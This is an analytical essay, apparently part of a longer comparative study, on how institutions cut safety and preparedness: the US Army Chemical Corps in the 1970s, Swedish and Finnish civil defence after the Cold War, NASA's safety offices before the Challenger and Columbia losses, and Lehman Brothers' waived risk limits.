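But the law did delay the Army's plan. In October 1973, nine months after the Army's announcement, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Neither side used chemical weapons, but the Israelis captured and examined a great deal of Soviet-made equipment. Most of the Soviet vehicles had filters to remove toxic chemicals from the air. The Israelis also found portable shelters against chemical attack and equipment for decontaminating tanks and aircraft.

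American specialists concluded that the Soviets were ready for extensive chemical warfare and might be planning to start it. The evidence that they were ready is much stronger than the evidence that they planned to start it. An army that only feared American gas would also put filters in its tanks, and even in 1986 American intelligence officials disagreed about whether the Soviets were likely to use chemical weapons against NATO. Still, it would have been reckless for the Army to assume that Soviet preparations were only defensive. The Soviets had an estimated 80,000 chemical specialists, about 35 times as many as the Chemical Corps had in 1975.

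The October 1973 war changed how much the Army knew about the chemical threat, or at least how seriously it took what it knew. The threat itself predated the war. The Soviets had already equipped those vehicles, and the International Red Cross had concluded in 1967 that chemical weapons had been used in Yemen's civil war. This counts against the January decision, because the Army already had good reason to think that chemical warfare remained a danger.

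In 1976 the Secretary of the Army reversed the decision to abolish the Corps, mainly because of the Soviet Union's ability to wage chemical war. The Corps's school reopened at Fort McClellan in December 1979, almost seven years after the announcement that led to its closure.

### Rebuilding

Reopening the school was an early step. The Army added 28 chemical companies between 1979 and 1990, according to Modern War Institute, and spending rose very quickly. Most of the later figures below come from GAO's *Chemical Warfare* (1986), a review of how well American forces could defend themselves. The 1975 figure for the Corps is from Mauroni, who may have counted its members slightly differently from GAO.

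| Measure | 1970s | 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Corps strength | 2,250 (1975) | 8,963 (1985, projected) |
| Army chemical specialists in Europe | 468 authorised posts (1977) | 2,509 people in post (1985) |
| Whole chemical warfare budget | $111 million (1978) | $1.27 billion (1986, requested) |

The 1986 request included $936 million for defence. Congress had generally given the armed forces most of what they asked for, so lack of money was no longer the main obstacle. The Army had more trouble finding people: it wanted 24,000 chemical specialists by 1987, and GAO thought it would have to add them dramatically faster to come close.

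New protective equipment was also slow to arrive, normally taking about eight years to get from the first exploration of an idea to approval for production. Contractors were wary of a field they saw as unstable, understandably, since the Army had tried to abolish their main customer, the Chemical Corps. Some delays had nothing to do with the 1970s. The Navy decided in fiscal 1981 to buy a British protective suit, but American manufacturers objected and secured a competitive test. Eight companies entered suits, none of which was adequate, and the Navy went back to the British one. Navy officials said this had delayed them by two years.

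GAO found that the Army had rewritten all its non-medical manuals on chemical defence since 1982 and that its training was much better. The Defense Department concluded from its own assessments that most American forces could survive an initial chemical attack. But a decade after the Army decided to keep the Corps, the armed forces still lacked the equipment to keep fighting for long in a contaminated area.

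American forces came close to needing their chemical defences in the Gulf War of 1991, because Iraq had chemical weapons and had used them against Iran. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and the American-led attack began the following January, so the Army had about five months to fix any problems left from the previous fourteen years. Iraq did not use its chemical weapons against the American forces. In April 1991, GAO's *Chemical Warfare* reported that many soldiers had never done their jobs in full protective gear. Many had also never worn it for four hours without a break, although Army policy required this.

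The renunciation can't explain all of this. By 1991 the Army had spent more than a decade rebuilding, with strong support from Congress. Yet in 1996 GAO found that commanders at every level still tended to give chemical and biological defence less attention than their ordinary missions, and warned that the remaining weaknesses were likely to cause needless casualties. The Army had also neglected the subject before it had any weapons programme to renounce. When American troops arrived in France in 1917, two years after large-scale gas warfare began there, they had to rely on the British and French for masks.

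## Civil defence in Sweden and Finland after the Cold War

When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, countries that had spent decades preparing for a Soviet attack had to decide how much of that preparation to keep. Sweden dismantled most of it, while Finland kept most of it. The two are worth comparing because they are neighbours, neither belonged to NATO at the time, and both joined the European Union in 1995.

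Sweden and Finland had both practised what Sweden calls total defence, which means preparing civilian society as well as the armed forces for war. In the civil half, government agencies, local councils, companies and volunteers prepare to protect civilians, maintain food and power supplies, keep hospitals running, and support the military. During the Cold War, the Swedish state held emergency stockpiles and designated companies that would have to keep producing in wartime.

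### From invasion defence to operations abroad

Sweden changed its doctrine in steps. Its 1996 defence resolution relied on adaptation. An invasion looked unlikely for years to come, so Sweden could keep smaller forces and enlarge them if the danger returned. According to a later paper from the Swedish parliament, the government wanted even the peacetime organisation behind those forces to be adaptable.

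On paper, this was a careful way to cut because it included a plan for reconstitution, but an army needs equipment to grow again. In spring 2000 parliament decided to close so many units that more than half of the armed forces' supplies looked likely to become surplus. The armed forces aimed to get rid of most of this surplus by the end of 2004. Riksdagens revisorer, parliament's auditors, found that the disposal was rushed and relied on arbitrary judgements and uncertain calculations. Some of the surplus was probably too old to be worth keeping, but separating it from useful equipment is hard to do well in a hurry.

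By 2004 the Swedish government had largely replaced territorial defence with smaller forces for operations abroad. The Ministry of Defence's *Our Future Defence* explained that tension had fallen since the early 1990s, both near Sweden and globally, and that Sweden now shared most of its threats with other countries. It said Swedish forces should react quickly, alongside EU partners, to stop conflicts early. The government's bill behind this policy, *Vårt framtida försvar* (2004), proposed cutting SEK 3 billion (roughly US$300 million) from annual spending on defence and emergency preparedness by the end of 2007. In 2010 Sweden stopped calling up conscripts.

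### What Sweden gave up

The Swedish state ended its emergency stockpiling in the late 1990s and planned instead to rely on trade within the EU, even in wartime. *Lagringsförmåga och lagringsstruktur i den svenska livsmedelskedjan*, a report on food storage by the consultancy Macklean, puts the value of the stockpiled goods at SEK 2.2 billion. According to an estimate in the budget bill, ending the stockpiles could save SEK 200 million a year.

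Shelter building almost stopped in Sweden in 2002. An official at the civil contingencies agency told The Local, an English-language news site, that the situation in Europe at the time gave no reason to build more. The existing shelters stayed in place, but over the next 15 years or so the agency typically checked only 1 or 2 per cent of them each year. At that rate it would have checked at most 30 per cent, leaving tens of thousands unchecked.

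Sweden essentially stopped planning for war in the early 2000s, according to Jönsson in *En introduktion till totalförsvar*, a guide published by the county administrative boards. Jönsson writes that civilian agencies kept working on preparedness but switched from war to peacetime crises. Some of the skills carried over, but planning for a forest fire doesn't require anyone to decide who will drive the lorries after the army has called up the drivers.

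Sweden also abolished its regional civil commanders, who coordinated civil defence across several counties and linked it to the military. A document published by FHT, a group that records the history of Swedish military communications, contains a warning that this would destroy a network of senior people built up over many years. In 2022 Sweden created six civil areas and put a county board in charge of coordination in each, so it had to rebuild much the same network.

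Swedish government agencies were still legally required to take the needs of total defence into account, and the government's budget bill for 2012 stressed that planning had to cover everything from peacetime crises to heightened alert. Yet *Den statliga styrningen av det civila försvarets uppbyggnad* (2025), a report by the national audit office, Riksrevisionen, found that civil defence work had been largely dormant for decades and had no earmarked money until 2018. The auditors also looked for an official explanation of what the duty required and could not find one. This is a fairly clear case of decoupling, though it may have come more from neglect than from any wish to mislead.

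### What Finland kept

| | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| State grain stocks | Ended in the late 1990s | Nine months of normal consumption (2026) |
| Shelters | About 65,000 | About 50,500 |
| Shelter places | About 7 million, for 10.6 million people | About 4.8 million, for 5.6 million people |
| Conscription | Stopped in 2010, resumed in 2018 | Never stopped |

The grain figure comes from the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finland has no shortage of fuels or grain because of the war*. The figure somewhat overstates what Finland held before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because in December 2022 the agency started buying about two and a half months' worth of extra grain. Finland also stores about five months' worth of fuel, according to Wikipedia's *National Emergency Supply Agency*, and keeps the exact contents of its reserves secret.

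Sweden and Finland have more similar shelter provision than their policies would suggest, because concrete shelters remain in place when doctrine changes. Sweden mainly stopped adding shelters and inspecting the old ones. Finnish law still requires developers to include a shelter in most large new buildings, so the number of shelter places grows as cities grow.

Finland also kept military service compulsory for men. This gives the country of 5.6 million people a reserve of around 870,000, from which it can raise a wartime force of about 280,000.

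Finland probably kept its stockpiles partly because of how it pays for them. The National Emergency Supply Agency (2025) covers its costs from a fund outside the state budget, which has long drawn its income from a levy on energy. The fund is worth about €2 billion, most of it tied up in stockpiles, and it can borrow up to €600 million with the government's permission. The stockpiles therefore don't have to compete with schools and hospitals for money every year. The agency has only about 100 staff, but it prepares for emergencies with a large network of businesses, and company representatives sit on its board.

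A uniquely vigilant public does not seem to explain all this. Many Finns hardly knew that the reserves existed, and some were still laughing at the idea of emergency preparedness in 2018, according to the Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness*. Finnish households are not especially well prepared either. In a survey reported in the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Overall situational picture of security of supply 16 December 2025* (2025), only 54 per cent of people said that their household could manage for 72 hours, as officially advised.

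### How much does doctrine explain?

Both countries had a severe economic crisis in the early 1990s. Finland's economy shrank by about a tenth between 1990 and 1993, roughly twice as much as Sweden's, yet Finland kept conscription and ordered 64 American fighter aircraft in 1992. So a budget crisis didn't force a country to abandon territorial defence. The comparison is less fair for the stockpiles, because Finland paid for those outside the budget.

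EU membership can't explain the difference either, since both countries joined on the same day and only Sweden treated European trade as a substitute for its stockpiles. Sweden also had no ally committed to defending it. In 2009 it declared that it would help an EU or Nordic country under attack and expected help in return, but that help was not guaranteed.

Geography is a much bigger problem for the comparison. Finland has a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, while Sweden has none. Once Russian troops had left the Baltic states in 1994, the danger to Sweden really was further away. The two countries' experience of war also differs. Finland fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944, lost about a tenth of its territory and had to resettle more than 400,000 people. Sweden has not fought a war since 1814. In *Finland is ready for the next crisis*, Ilomäki (2025), a specialist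 at the supply agency, attributes Finnish preparedness to geography, climate and history. Finland's doctrine may well have stayed the same because Russia was still its neighbour.

The dates are also evidence against doctrine as the original cause. Eriksson, Ottosson and Jansson (2025), who studied the register of companies with wartime duties, trace the cuts in the economic part of civil defence to the defence resolution of 1987. A chapter in *Beredskap är det nya gröna* (2025), a history from the Swedish academy of agriculture and forestry (KSLA), dates the dismantling of food preparedness from the mid-1980s. Sweden therefore started these cuts before the Cold War ended and about a decade before the doctrine of adaptation. The wind-down was also slow, and officials were still adding companies to the register in 1997 or 1998.

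The change in doctrine explains the depth of Sweden's cuts better than a reduced threat or a need to save money does. If Sweden had only felt safer or had less to spend, it could have held smaller stockpiles and kept a few hundred people planning for war. The SEK 200 million a year it expected to save on stockpiles was only about half a per cent of its defence budget. Giving up war planning almost entirely makes more sense if the government no longer thought that defending Swedish territory was the main task.

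Sweden's decision on the stockpiles was arguably reasonable at the time. Over 25 years it would have saved about SEK 5 billion, more than twice the value of the goods, and Sweden was not at war in those years. The decision looks worse as preparation for a future crisis, because Sweden also ran down the planning and expertise it would need to rebuild.

### Sweden starts again

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and in April 2015 the Swedish government decided to resume planning for total defence. For the next three years it earmarked no money for civil defence, and agencies generally did little until they had such funding. Funding rose from SEK 0.4 billion in 2018 to 5.9 billion in 2024, but Riksrevisionen concluded that the work did not begin in earnest until 2022, when Sweden reorganised its civil defence and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

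Before the 2020 defence resolution, agencies asked for SEK 9.7 billion, but the Swedish government settled on the 4.2 billion that a defence commission had proposed three years earlier. It also kept its instructions vague. When it later began pressing agencies to act, it issued so many assignments and reporting requirements that they slowed the practical work. The auditors counted over 600 civil defence assignments in agencies' annual instructions over the decade, although this total counts an assignment once for each agency that received it.

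A protection can disappear without anyone deciding to end it, as happened with medicines in Sweden. The state pharmacy company had been responsible for supplying medicines in a crisis or war, but nobody took over that duty when Sweden abolished the company's monopoly. Health authorities had been pointing out weaknesses in the medicine supply since 2007. After several inquiries, a 2023 report on emergency pharmacies recommended further investigation. The health ministry objected to the auditors' criticism and pointed to other measures, including SEK 1 billion for the regions to buy medicines. But the pharmacies' role in wartime was still unsettled when the audit ended.

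The 2022 reorganisation gave 61 agencies special preparedness duties and grouped most of them into ten sectors, such as energy and transport. By the end of 2025, 67 agencies had these duties and there were 12 sectors. On 1 January 2026 the civil contingencies agency became the Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency (Myndigheten för civilt försvar).

Spending has kept growing. According to the Government Offices of Sweden's *Defence Resolution 2025-2030*, civil defence will get more than SEK 37.5 billion by 2030, and military defence more than 170 billion. Spread evenly over six years, the civil share is a little over 6 billion a year. The agency MSB estimated in *Civilt försvar mot 2030* (2022) that an adequate civil defence would cost up to 27 billion a year from 2026. That is far more than the planned spending, though the two figures may not cover quite the same things.

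Sweden is using some of the money to replace what it gave up in the 1990s. The Government Offices of Sweden's *New package for stronger civil defence* (2025) sets aside SEK 2.1 billion for food and drinking water in 2026–2028, including grain stockpiles. In February 2026, Regeringen's *Beredskapslager i livsmedelskedjan* (2026) proposed a law requiring the country to hold emergency stocks of food-chain goods. By May the government had begun procuring the grain. The change for shelters was more modest. Under a new law that took effect in June, county boards will take over inspections from January 2027.

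The latest official assessment, Myndigheten för civilt försvar's *Förmågan inom det civila försvaret 2026* (2026), reports progress in every sector but says the pace must increase urgently. Many organisations still could not keep essential services running for long if they lost most outside supplies. Sweden also needs better physical protection for critical infrastructure, more capacity to repair it, more staff for wartime, and clearer ways to decide who gets scarce resources.

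Outsiders can't easily tell how far the rebuilding has got. The agency keeps its ratings of individual sectors secret, and it had less information than in earlier years. Time was short, so it sent a simpler questionnaire to the agencies leading each sector, and most of them could not consult private companies or local councils. The agency also warns against comparing its new ratings directly with the old ones, because joining NATO in March 2024 raised the standard that Sweden's civil defence has to meet.

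The government has started to fill some of the gaps. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Sluggish expansion of civil defence* (2025), the English summary of its audit, pointed out that nobody in central government had overall charge of construction and repair in wartime. In September 2026 the government told the civil defence agency to develop a basic ability to coordinate this work nationally (Regeringen, *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för civilt försvar att utveckla nationell samordning*, 2026). Private companies may be harder to bring in. They run much of what Sweden would need in a war, but the most useful preparations are often unprofitable, and the agency thinks many companies won't make them unless the state requires them or pays for them.

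## NASA's safety organisation before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

The Soviet Union did not attack the United States or Sweden after they cut their defences, so nobody knows how many more people might have died in an attack because of those cuts. NASA, the American space agency, scaled back its safety work twice, and each time it later lost a Space Shuttle. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed all seven crew members.

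The Shuttle was a winged spacecraft that rode into orbit on a large fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters, then glided back to a runway. Before each accident, NASA adopted a view of the Shuttle that made close checking seem less necessary. It declared the vehicle "operational" in 1982, and in 1995 it took the advice of a committee that called it "mature".

### Operational after four flights

NASA declared the Shuttle "operational" after only four test flights. The word suggested something like an airliner, and President Reagan had made "routine access to space" a national goal. Richard Truly, who ran NASA's space flight office after Challenger, thought the label had fooled nobody inside the programme, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

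In a chapter of its 1986 report titled "The Silent Safety Program", the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, found that several safety offices had lost staff or been reorganised after NASA declared the shuttle operational. The apparent reason was that managers thought routine flights would need less checking. Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters, was losing safety staff while the number of flights was rising, though the chapter gives no headcount.

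The Chief Engineer at NASA headquarters was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. Only two of them worked on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth.

The reporting lines were also a problem. Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw Shuttle hardware development. At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, most safety offices reported to the supervisors responsible for preparing the Shuttle for launch.

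In 1983 NASA also reduced its internal reporting of faults. Until then, Marshall and the other project offices had to report every problem and trend in flight-critical hardware to the Shuttle's programme managers at Johnson Space Center in Houston. After the change, they had to report only problems with hardware that projects shared or with the interfaces between their hardware. Martin Raines, Johnson's director of safety, had requested the change. The programme's management received none of the monthly problem lists that Marshall issued in 1984 and 1985.

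Raines explained in a May 1986 memo that the old rules were not productive for the operational phase of the programme. This is the clearest evidence that the new doctrine caused a cut. Although he wrote the memo after the Challenger accident, he had little to gain by then from giving that reason.

NASA also made cuts that the doctrine doesn't explain. A crew safety panel of engineers, managers and astronauts met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. NASA had meant it to last through the flight tests, but it had effectively stopped by 1980, before the Shuttle first flew.

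### The booster seals

Each shuttle booster was built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. In the first nine flights, NASA found only one case of gas damaging or leaking past the rings in these joints. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, such damage or leakage occurred on more than half the missions.

Damage to the O-rings in the shuttle's boosters became common at about the time technicians doubled the pressure in a leak test, which sometimes blew holes in the putty protecting the rings. Anyone who had listed the flights in order could have seen the increase, but nobody had assembled the data. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality, told the Rogers Commission that, assembled properly, the data "just jumps off the page". In 1985 the project office was still telling headquarters that higher pressure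 would reduce the damage.

On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay because they feared that the cold would affect the rings in the booster joints. Thirty-four people joined a conference call about the recommendation, but none came from a safety office because nobody had thought to invite safety staff. Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation, and NASA launched the next morning. One of the joints failed.

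### Vaughan's objection

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that by following them they had come to accept more and more damage. She rejected the popular account that managers knew the Challenger launch was dangerous and went ahead to keep to the schedule. The Rogers Commission had given that account some support by describing a conflict between engineering data and management judgements.

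When engineers first found a damaged O-ring in a shuttle booster joint, they worked out that the joint could tolerate that much damage, and a formal review approved the risk before the next flight. They then treated damage of that kind as normal. If a later flight came back with more, they compared it with what the joint had already survived and found that some margin remained, and the next review approved that risk too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

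In February 1985, for example, engineers predicted that gas would erode the main ring in another booster joint, at the nozzle, by at most 0.070 inches. On a flight that April, the erosion reached 0.171 inches, and NASA kept flying the Shuttle.

NASA's behaviour between the Challenger and Columbia accidents also fits Vaughan's account. The agency stopped launches several times, sometimes for months, over faults it recognised as serious, such as bad wiring. Managers who always put the schedule first would not have done that.

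Her account fits the night before Challenger's launch less well. A Thiokol executive told a colleague to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", and the company's managers then overruled their own engineers. NASA normally required numbers in its reviews, so asking Thiokol for them followed the rules. But the engineers, who normally had to show that it was safe to fly, had to show that night that it was unsafe. Marshall had also broken a written rule by failing to tell the programme managers in Houston about a formal launch constraint it put on the next six missions after the April 1985 flight. The constraint meant that the fault was serious enough to justify not launching.

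If Vaughan is mostly right, an inspector checking whether people followed procedure would have found little wrong. NASA needed someone to compare the damage from all 24 earlier flights and ask why the limit on acceptable damage kept changing. A safety office needs time for this work and enough standing to make engineers reopen questions they consider settled.

### Mature in 1995

After the Challenger accident, NASA created a safety office at headquarters, as the Rogers Commission had recommended, but did not give it direct authority over safety staff at the space centres. Those staff still got most of their funding from the activities they checked. In 1991, less than three years after Shuttle flights resumed, NASA set out to save 3 to 5 per cent of the Shuttle budget each year. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA was responding to a perception that it had overreacted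 to Challenger and built a bloated system of inspections.

Daniel Goldin, an aerospace executive, took over NASA in 1992 and made "faster, better, cheaper" its slogan. He wanted its engineers to work on the space station and on sending people to Mars, and to leave the repetitive work of flying the Shuttle to companies. He also followed the management theorist W. Edwards Deming, who held that people should answer for the quality of their own work and that separate checks could do more harm than good. Goldin called warnings about budget cuts affecting Shuttle safety "a bunch of crap" in 1994.

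In March 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early American space flight, described the Shuttle as "a mature and reliable system". The committee said NASA could therefore run it with considerably less oversight. The Kraft report advised NASA to freeze the design, hand operations to a single company and cut its safety and quality staff "without reducing safety".

In October 1996 NASA signed a contract with United Space Alliance, a joint venture of the two largest Shuttle contractors, which took over 61 per cent of the operations contracts. The company could keep 35 per cent of any money it saved, but it had to meet safety conditions before earning any performance fee. NASA moved from "oversight", in which its own inspectors checked the work, towards "insight", in which it relied more on reviews and on data from the contractor.

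| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Shuttle workforce, including contractors | 30,091 (1993) | 17,462 (2002) |
| NASA's own Shuttle staff | 3,781 (1993) | 1,718 (2002) |
| NASA's Shuttle staff at headquarters | 120 (1993) | 12 (2002) |
| Annual budget for Shuttle upgrades | $454.5 million (1994) | $175.2 million (1999) |
| Government inspection points at Marshall | 49,000 (1990) | 13,700 (2002) |

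Kennedy Space Center cut its mandatory government inspections by more than 80 per cent. The staff figures cover everyone who worked on the Shuttle, so they don't show how many safety specialists left. The Board found that number hard to determine because some people held several safety jobs at once, which hid the shortage.

Many people objected at the time. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts that Congress set up after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, said the word "mature" suggested complacency. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton that NASA was about to lose its most important protection, a system in which a government team and a contractor team checked each other's work. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the Shuttle programme at headquarters, resigned when Goldin moved the programme's management back to Houston, where it had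 been before Challenger.

Other reviewers were less worried. In 1994 the National Academy of Public Administration concluded that NASA had made its first round of cuts mainly by becoming more efficient. The safety panel itself reviewed the new contract in November 1996 and found that streamlining had not created unacceptable risks.

Budget cuts explain much of the scaling back of NASA's safety organisation before the Columbia accident. Over the preceding decade, the Shuttle's budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power, while NASA's whole budget lost 13 per cent. If the Shuttle's budget had fallen only in proportion to NASA's, it would have lost about a third as much. Much of the remaining loss came from NASA's decision to protect its other projects, above all the International Space Station. In 1994 the White House ruled that any overspending on the station had to come out of the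 human space flight budget, in which the Shuttle was the only other large programme.

The cuts also started before Goldin arrived and four years before the Kraft report, so the idea of a mature Shuttle can't have caused the first ones. That idea gave managers a reason to think they could remove checks safely, which probably affected what they cut after 1995.

NASA began to reverse its cuts before the Columbia accident. After two close calls on a flight in July 1999, Goldin appointed a team to review the Shuttle. The team reported in March 2000 that the desire to cut costs was eroding risk management, and that the safety organisation should return to independent oversight instead of acting as a "safety auditor". NASA stopped shrinking its workforce and said it would hire several hundred people at the human space flight centres. Spending on upgrades rose to $379.5 million in 2002, but NASA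 cut its planned five-year spending on them by a third to cover rising operating costs.

### In the room but silent

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but Shuttle managers refused. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere two weeks later, hot gas entered the damaged wing and destroyed it.

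This time NASA had safety staff at the meetings. They sat with the team that analysed the strike, with the engineers who evaluated problems during the flight, and on the mission's management team. According to the Board, they simply listened and agreed.

The way NASA paid for safety work helps explain the safety engineers' silence. Each programme bought safety services from a space centre and decided how much to buy. If a safety engineer had suspected that foam could break a wing panel, the Shuttle programme would have had to pay for a test that might ground its own fleet. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board ran such a test after the accident, and the foam knocked a hole in the panel. Hiring more safety engineers would not have solved this problem, because they could only do the testing that the programme agreed to fund.

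Safety staff also lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis, so in meetings they could only approve the programme's calculations or argue with people who almost always knew more. For Columbia, those calculations came from a model called Crater, and the foam that hit the shuttle was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Engineers with their own budget and test data could have challenged the use of Crater.

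Some posts created conflicts of interest. One division chief at Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the Shuttle programme and headquarters at different points in the same safety process. Before each launch, the chief ran a safety review for headquarters while also advising the programme on safety, and so had to independently judge work that was partly their own.

Managers at Kennedy Space Center discouraged inspectors from formally rejecting contractors' work and told them to help fix it instead, which left no record of the fault. Between October 2000 and March 2003, inspectors recorded 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections. That rate, about one in 7,000, is hard to believe for a vehicle as complicated as the Shuttle.

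### How much can the cuts explain?

The faults behind both accidents were older than the cuts. The Rogers Commission traced the Challenger accident to the original design of the booster joint and found that Thiokol had not accepted warning signs in early tests. Foam had been hitting the Shuttle for 22 years when Columbia was lost, and even before the first launch NASA had budgeted for replacing damaged heat-shield tiles. Engineers had therefore started to treat such damage as normal well before the "faster, better, cheaper" years.

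The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that NASA's safety offices already got their money from the programmes they oversaw during the Apollo era. The Rogers Commission described Apollo as having an extensive safety system. Both can be right, since a large safety staff can do good work without being independent, particularly when money is plentiful and managers want to hear about problems.

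Two accidents are too few to show whether the 1990s cuts made the Shuttle more dangerous. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment put the chance of a successful flight at between 97 and 99 per cent. NASA lost one Shuttle in the first 25 flights and one in the next 88, an overall success rate of about 98 per cent. A second loss by 2003 was therefore roughly what forecasters had expected before most of the cuts.

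The case against the cuts depends on the specific opportunities NASA missed, and for Challenger it is fairly strong. After the 1983 change, Marshall no longer had to report problems it would previously have sent to Houston, and an understaffed office never identified the trend in the damage. The Rogers Commission thought that a properly working safety programme might have prevented the accident.

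The best evidence for Columbia concerns the contractor Boeing, which had recently moved the work of running the Crater model from California to Houston. In October 2002 the Shuttle programme had predicted that the move would raise the risk to missions, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. The accident flight was the first on which the Houston engineers did the analysis without guidance from California. They used the model far outside its limits, and nobody asked the old team for help.

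The Board went further and argued that "history is cause". It listed the description of the Shuttle as operational among the accident's organisational causes, alongside tight budgets, schedule pressure and the compromises behind the original design, in a formal statement reproduced in Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. It also found that Columbia had repeated Challenger's pattern of creeping acceptance. That finding does not independently support Vaughan, because she advised the Board and its comparison of the two accidents draws heavily on her book.

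The cuts made it less likely that anyone would catch two faults that NASA had already come to accept, but they did not cause the accidents by themselves. Independence probably mattered more than staff numbers, at least for Columbia, because the safety staff in the meetings had no tests of their own with which to challenge the programme's analysis.

### An independent engineering authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted to take control of technical requirements away from the people responsible for cost and schedule. In 2003 the Shuttle had 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. Of these, 3,233 were flying under waivers, which are formal permissions to depart from a requirement. NASA had not reviewed more than a third of these waivers in ten years.

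The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority that would set technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct authority over the Shuttle's safety staff, which the Rogers Commission had asked for 17 years earlier.

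One of its models was the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. That programme makes the engineers who own the technical requirements responsible for safety, instead of leaving it to a separate office that can only comment.

NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) to do what the Shuttle's safety staff could not. By 2004 it was carrying out independent tests, analysis and reviews across the agency, according to NASA's return-to-flight plan (2004). The *2025 NESC Technical Update* describes the center still doing the same kind of work on NASA's high-risk projects.

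The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel still worries about whether NASA can use its independent authority well. The panel's chair wrote in the letter introducing the *ASAP Annual Report for 2024* (2025) that leadership, risk management and safety culture had been a primary focus for two years. In its next report, released in February 2026, the panel named technical authority as one of several connected problems, along with staffing, budgets and the way NASA buys spacecraft, according to a NASA summary. The panel also praised the agency's efforts to manage risk better during a turbulent year.

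Some of the panel's concerns resemble those of the 1990s. Budget cuts were set to reduce NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. NASA also increasingly buys flights as a service from companies that own the spacecraft, which makes it less clear who is responsible for safety. Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) reported that the panel urged stronger oversight of these arrangements. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman replied that the agency was already rethinking how it buys spacecraft and converting some contractor jobs back into government ones.

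The panel also asked NASA to require officials to declare accidents and serious close calls promptly. Shuttle managers had declined to class a large foam strike in October 2002 as an in-flight anomaly, and Columbia flew three months later without a fix. NASA classed the crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, but Isaacman did not present the findings until February 2026, more than a year and a half after the launch.

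## Risk limits at Lehman Brothers, 2006–2008

The bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, led to an inquiry that made its decisions about financial risk public, as the inquiry after each accident had done for NASA's decisions. Lehman filed on 15 September 2008, in the largest bankruptcy case ever, and the court later appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why it had failed and whether it had grounds to sue anyone. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) drew on internal emails and on interviews with executives, directors and regulators.

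Lehman's executives raised, waived or ignored risk limits that got in the way of a new strategy. The firm kept a large risk department, a full set of limits and a regular programme of stress tests, so an outsider counting staff or reading its policies would have seen little sign of a cut.

### From moving to storage

Lehman had long described its business as "moving". It made or bought loans mainly to bundle them into securities and sell them to investors, who then bore the risk. In 2006 its executives decided to do more "storage", which meant keeping assets on its own balance sheet as longer-term investments. Richard Fuld, the chief executive, believed that other banks were making a lot of money this way and that Lehman was missing out.

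In March 2006 David Goldfarb, a senior executive, presented a plan to increase revenue by 13 per cent a year. To support this, Lehman would increase its balance sheet, capital and appetite for risk by 15 per cent a year each. The new investments were mainly in commercial property, private equity and leveraged loans, which are loans to heavily indebted companies, often ones being bought with borrowed money. Executives knew that leveraged loans paid poorly for their risk, but Fuld and two colleagues believed that every dollar Lehman earned on one would bring in five dollars of later business.

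Lehman was badly placed to hold assets it might be unable to sell. It had about $700 billion of assets and only about $25 billion of capital, so a fall of less than 4 per cent in the value of the assets would have wiped out the capital. It also had to borrow tens or hundreds of billions of dollars every day from lenders who could refuse to renew. A bank in that position may need cash quickly, and it can't get much by selling office buildings in a falling market. If it sells them at a loss, lenders start to doubt the value of everything else it owns.

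In the second half of 2006, problems appeared in subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit. Lehman's executives thought the trouble would stay in that market. They had gained ground on competitors by expanding in earlier downturns and decided to do so again. Between the end of 2006 and early 2008, Lehman's net assets grew by 48 per cent to $397 billion, and its less liquid assets doubled to $175 billion. Some of this growth was involuntary, because Lehman kept making mortgages that it could no longer sell.

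### The limit on a single deal

Lehman's risk limit for individual leveraged loans capped both the size of a loan and the estimated loss if it went wrong. Lehman had agreed with the credit rating agencies to adopt this limit and told outsiders that it would make exceptions only in "rare circumstances".

The limit was unpopular because it forced Lehman to turn down some big deals or take a smaller share of them. Lehman had less capital than its competitors, so its limit was lower. In late 2006 its executives decided to stop enforcing the limit. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, wanted to keep it, and so did Alex Kirk, even though he ran the lending business. Fuld and two other executives overruled them.

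By July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals that exceeded its $250 million limit on losses, some by a factor of six. On 24 of its largest deals, it had promised roughly $10 billion more than the limit allowed.

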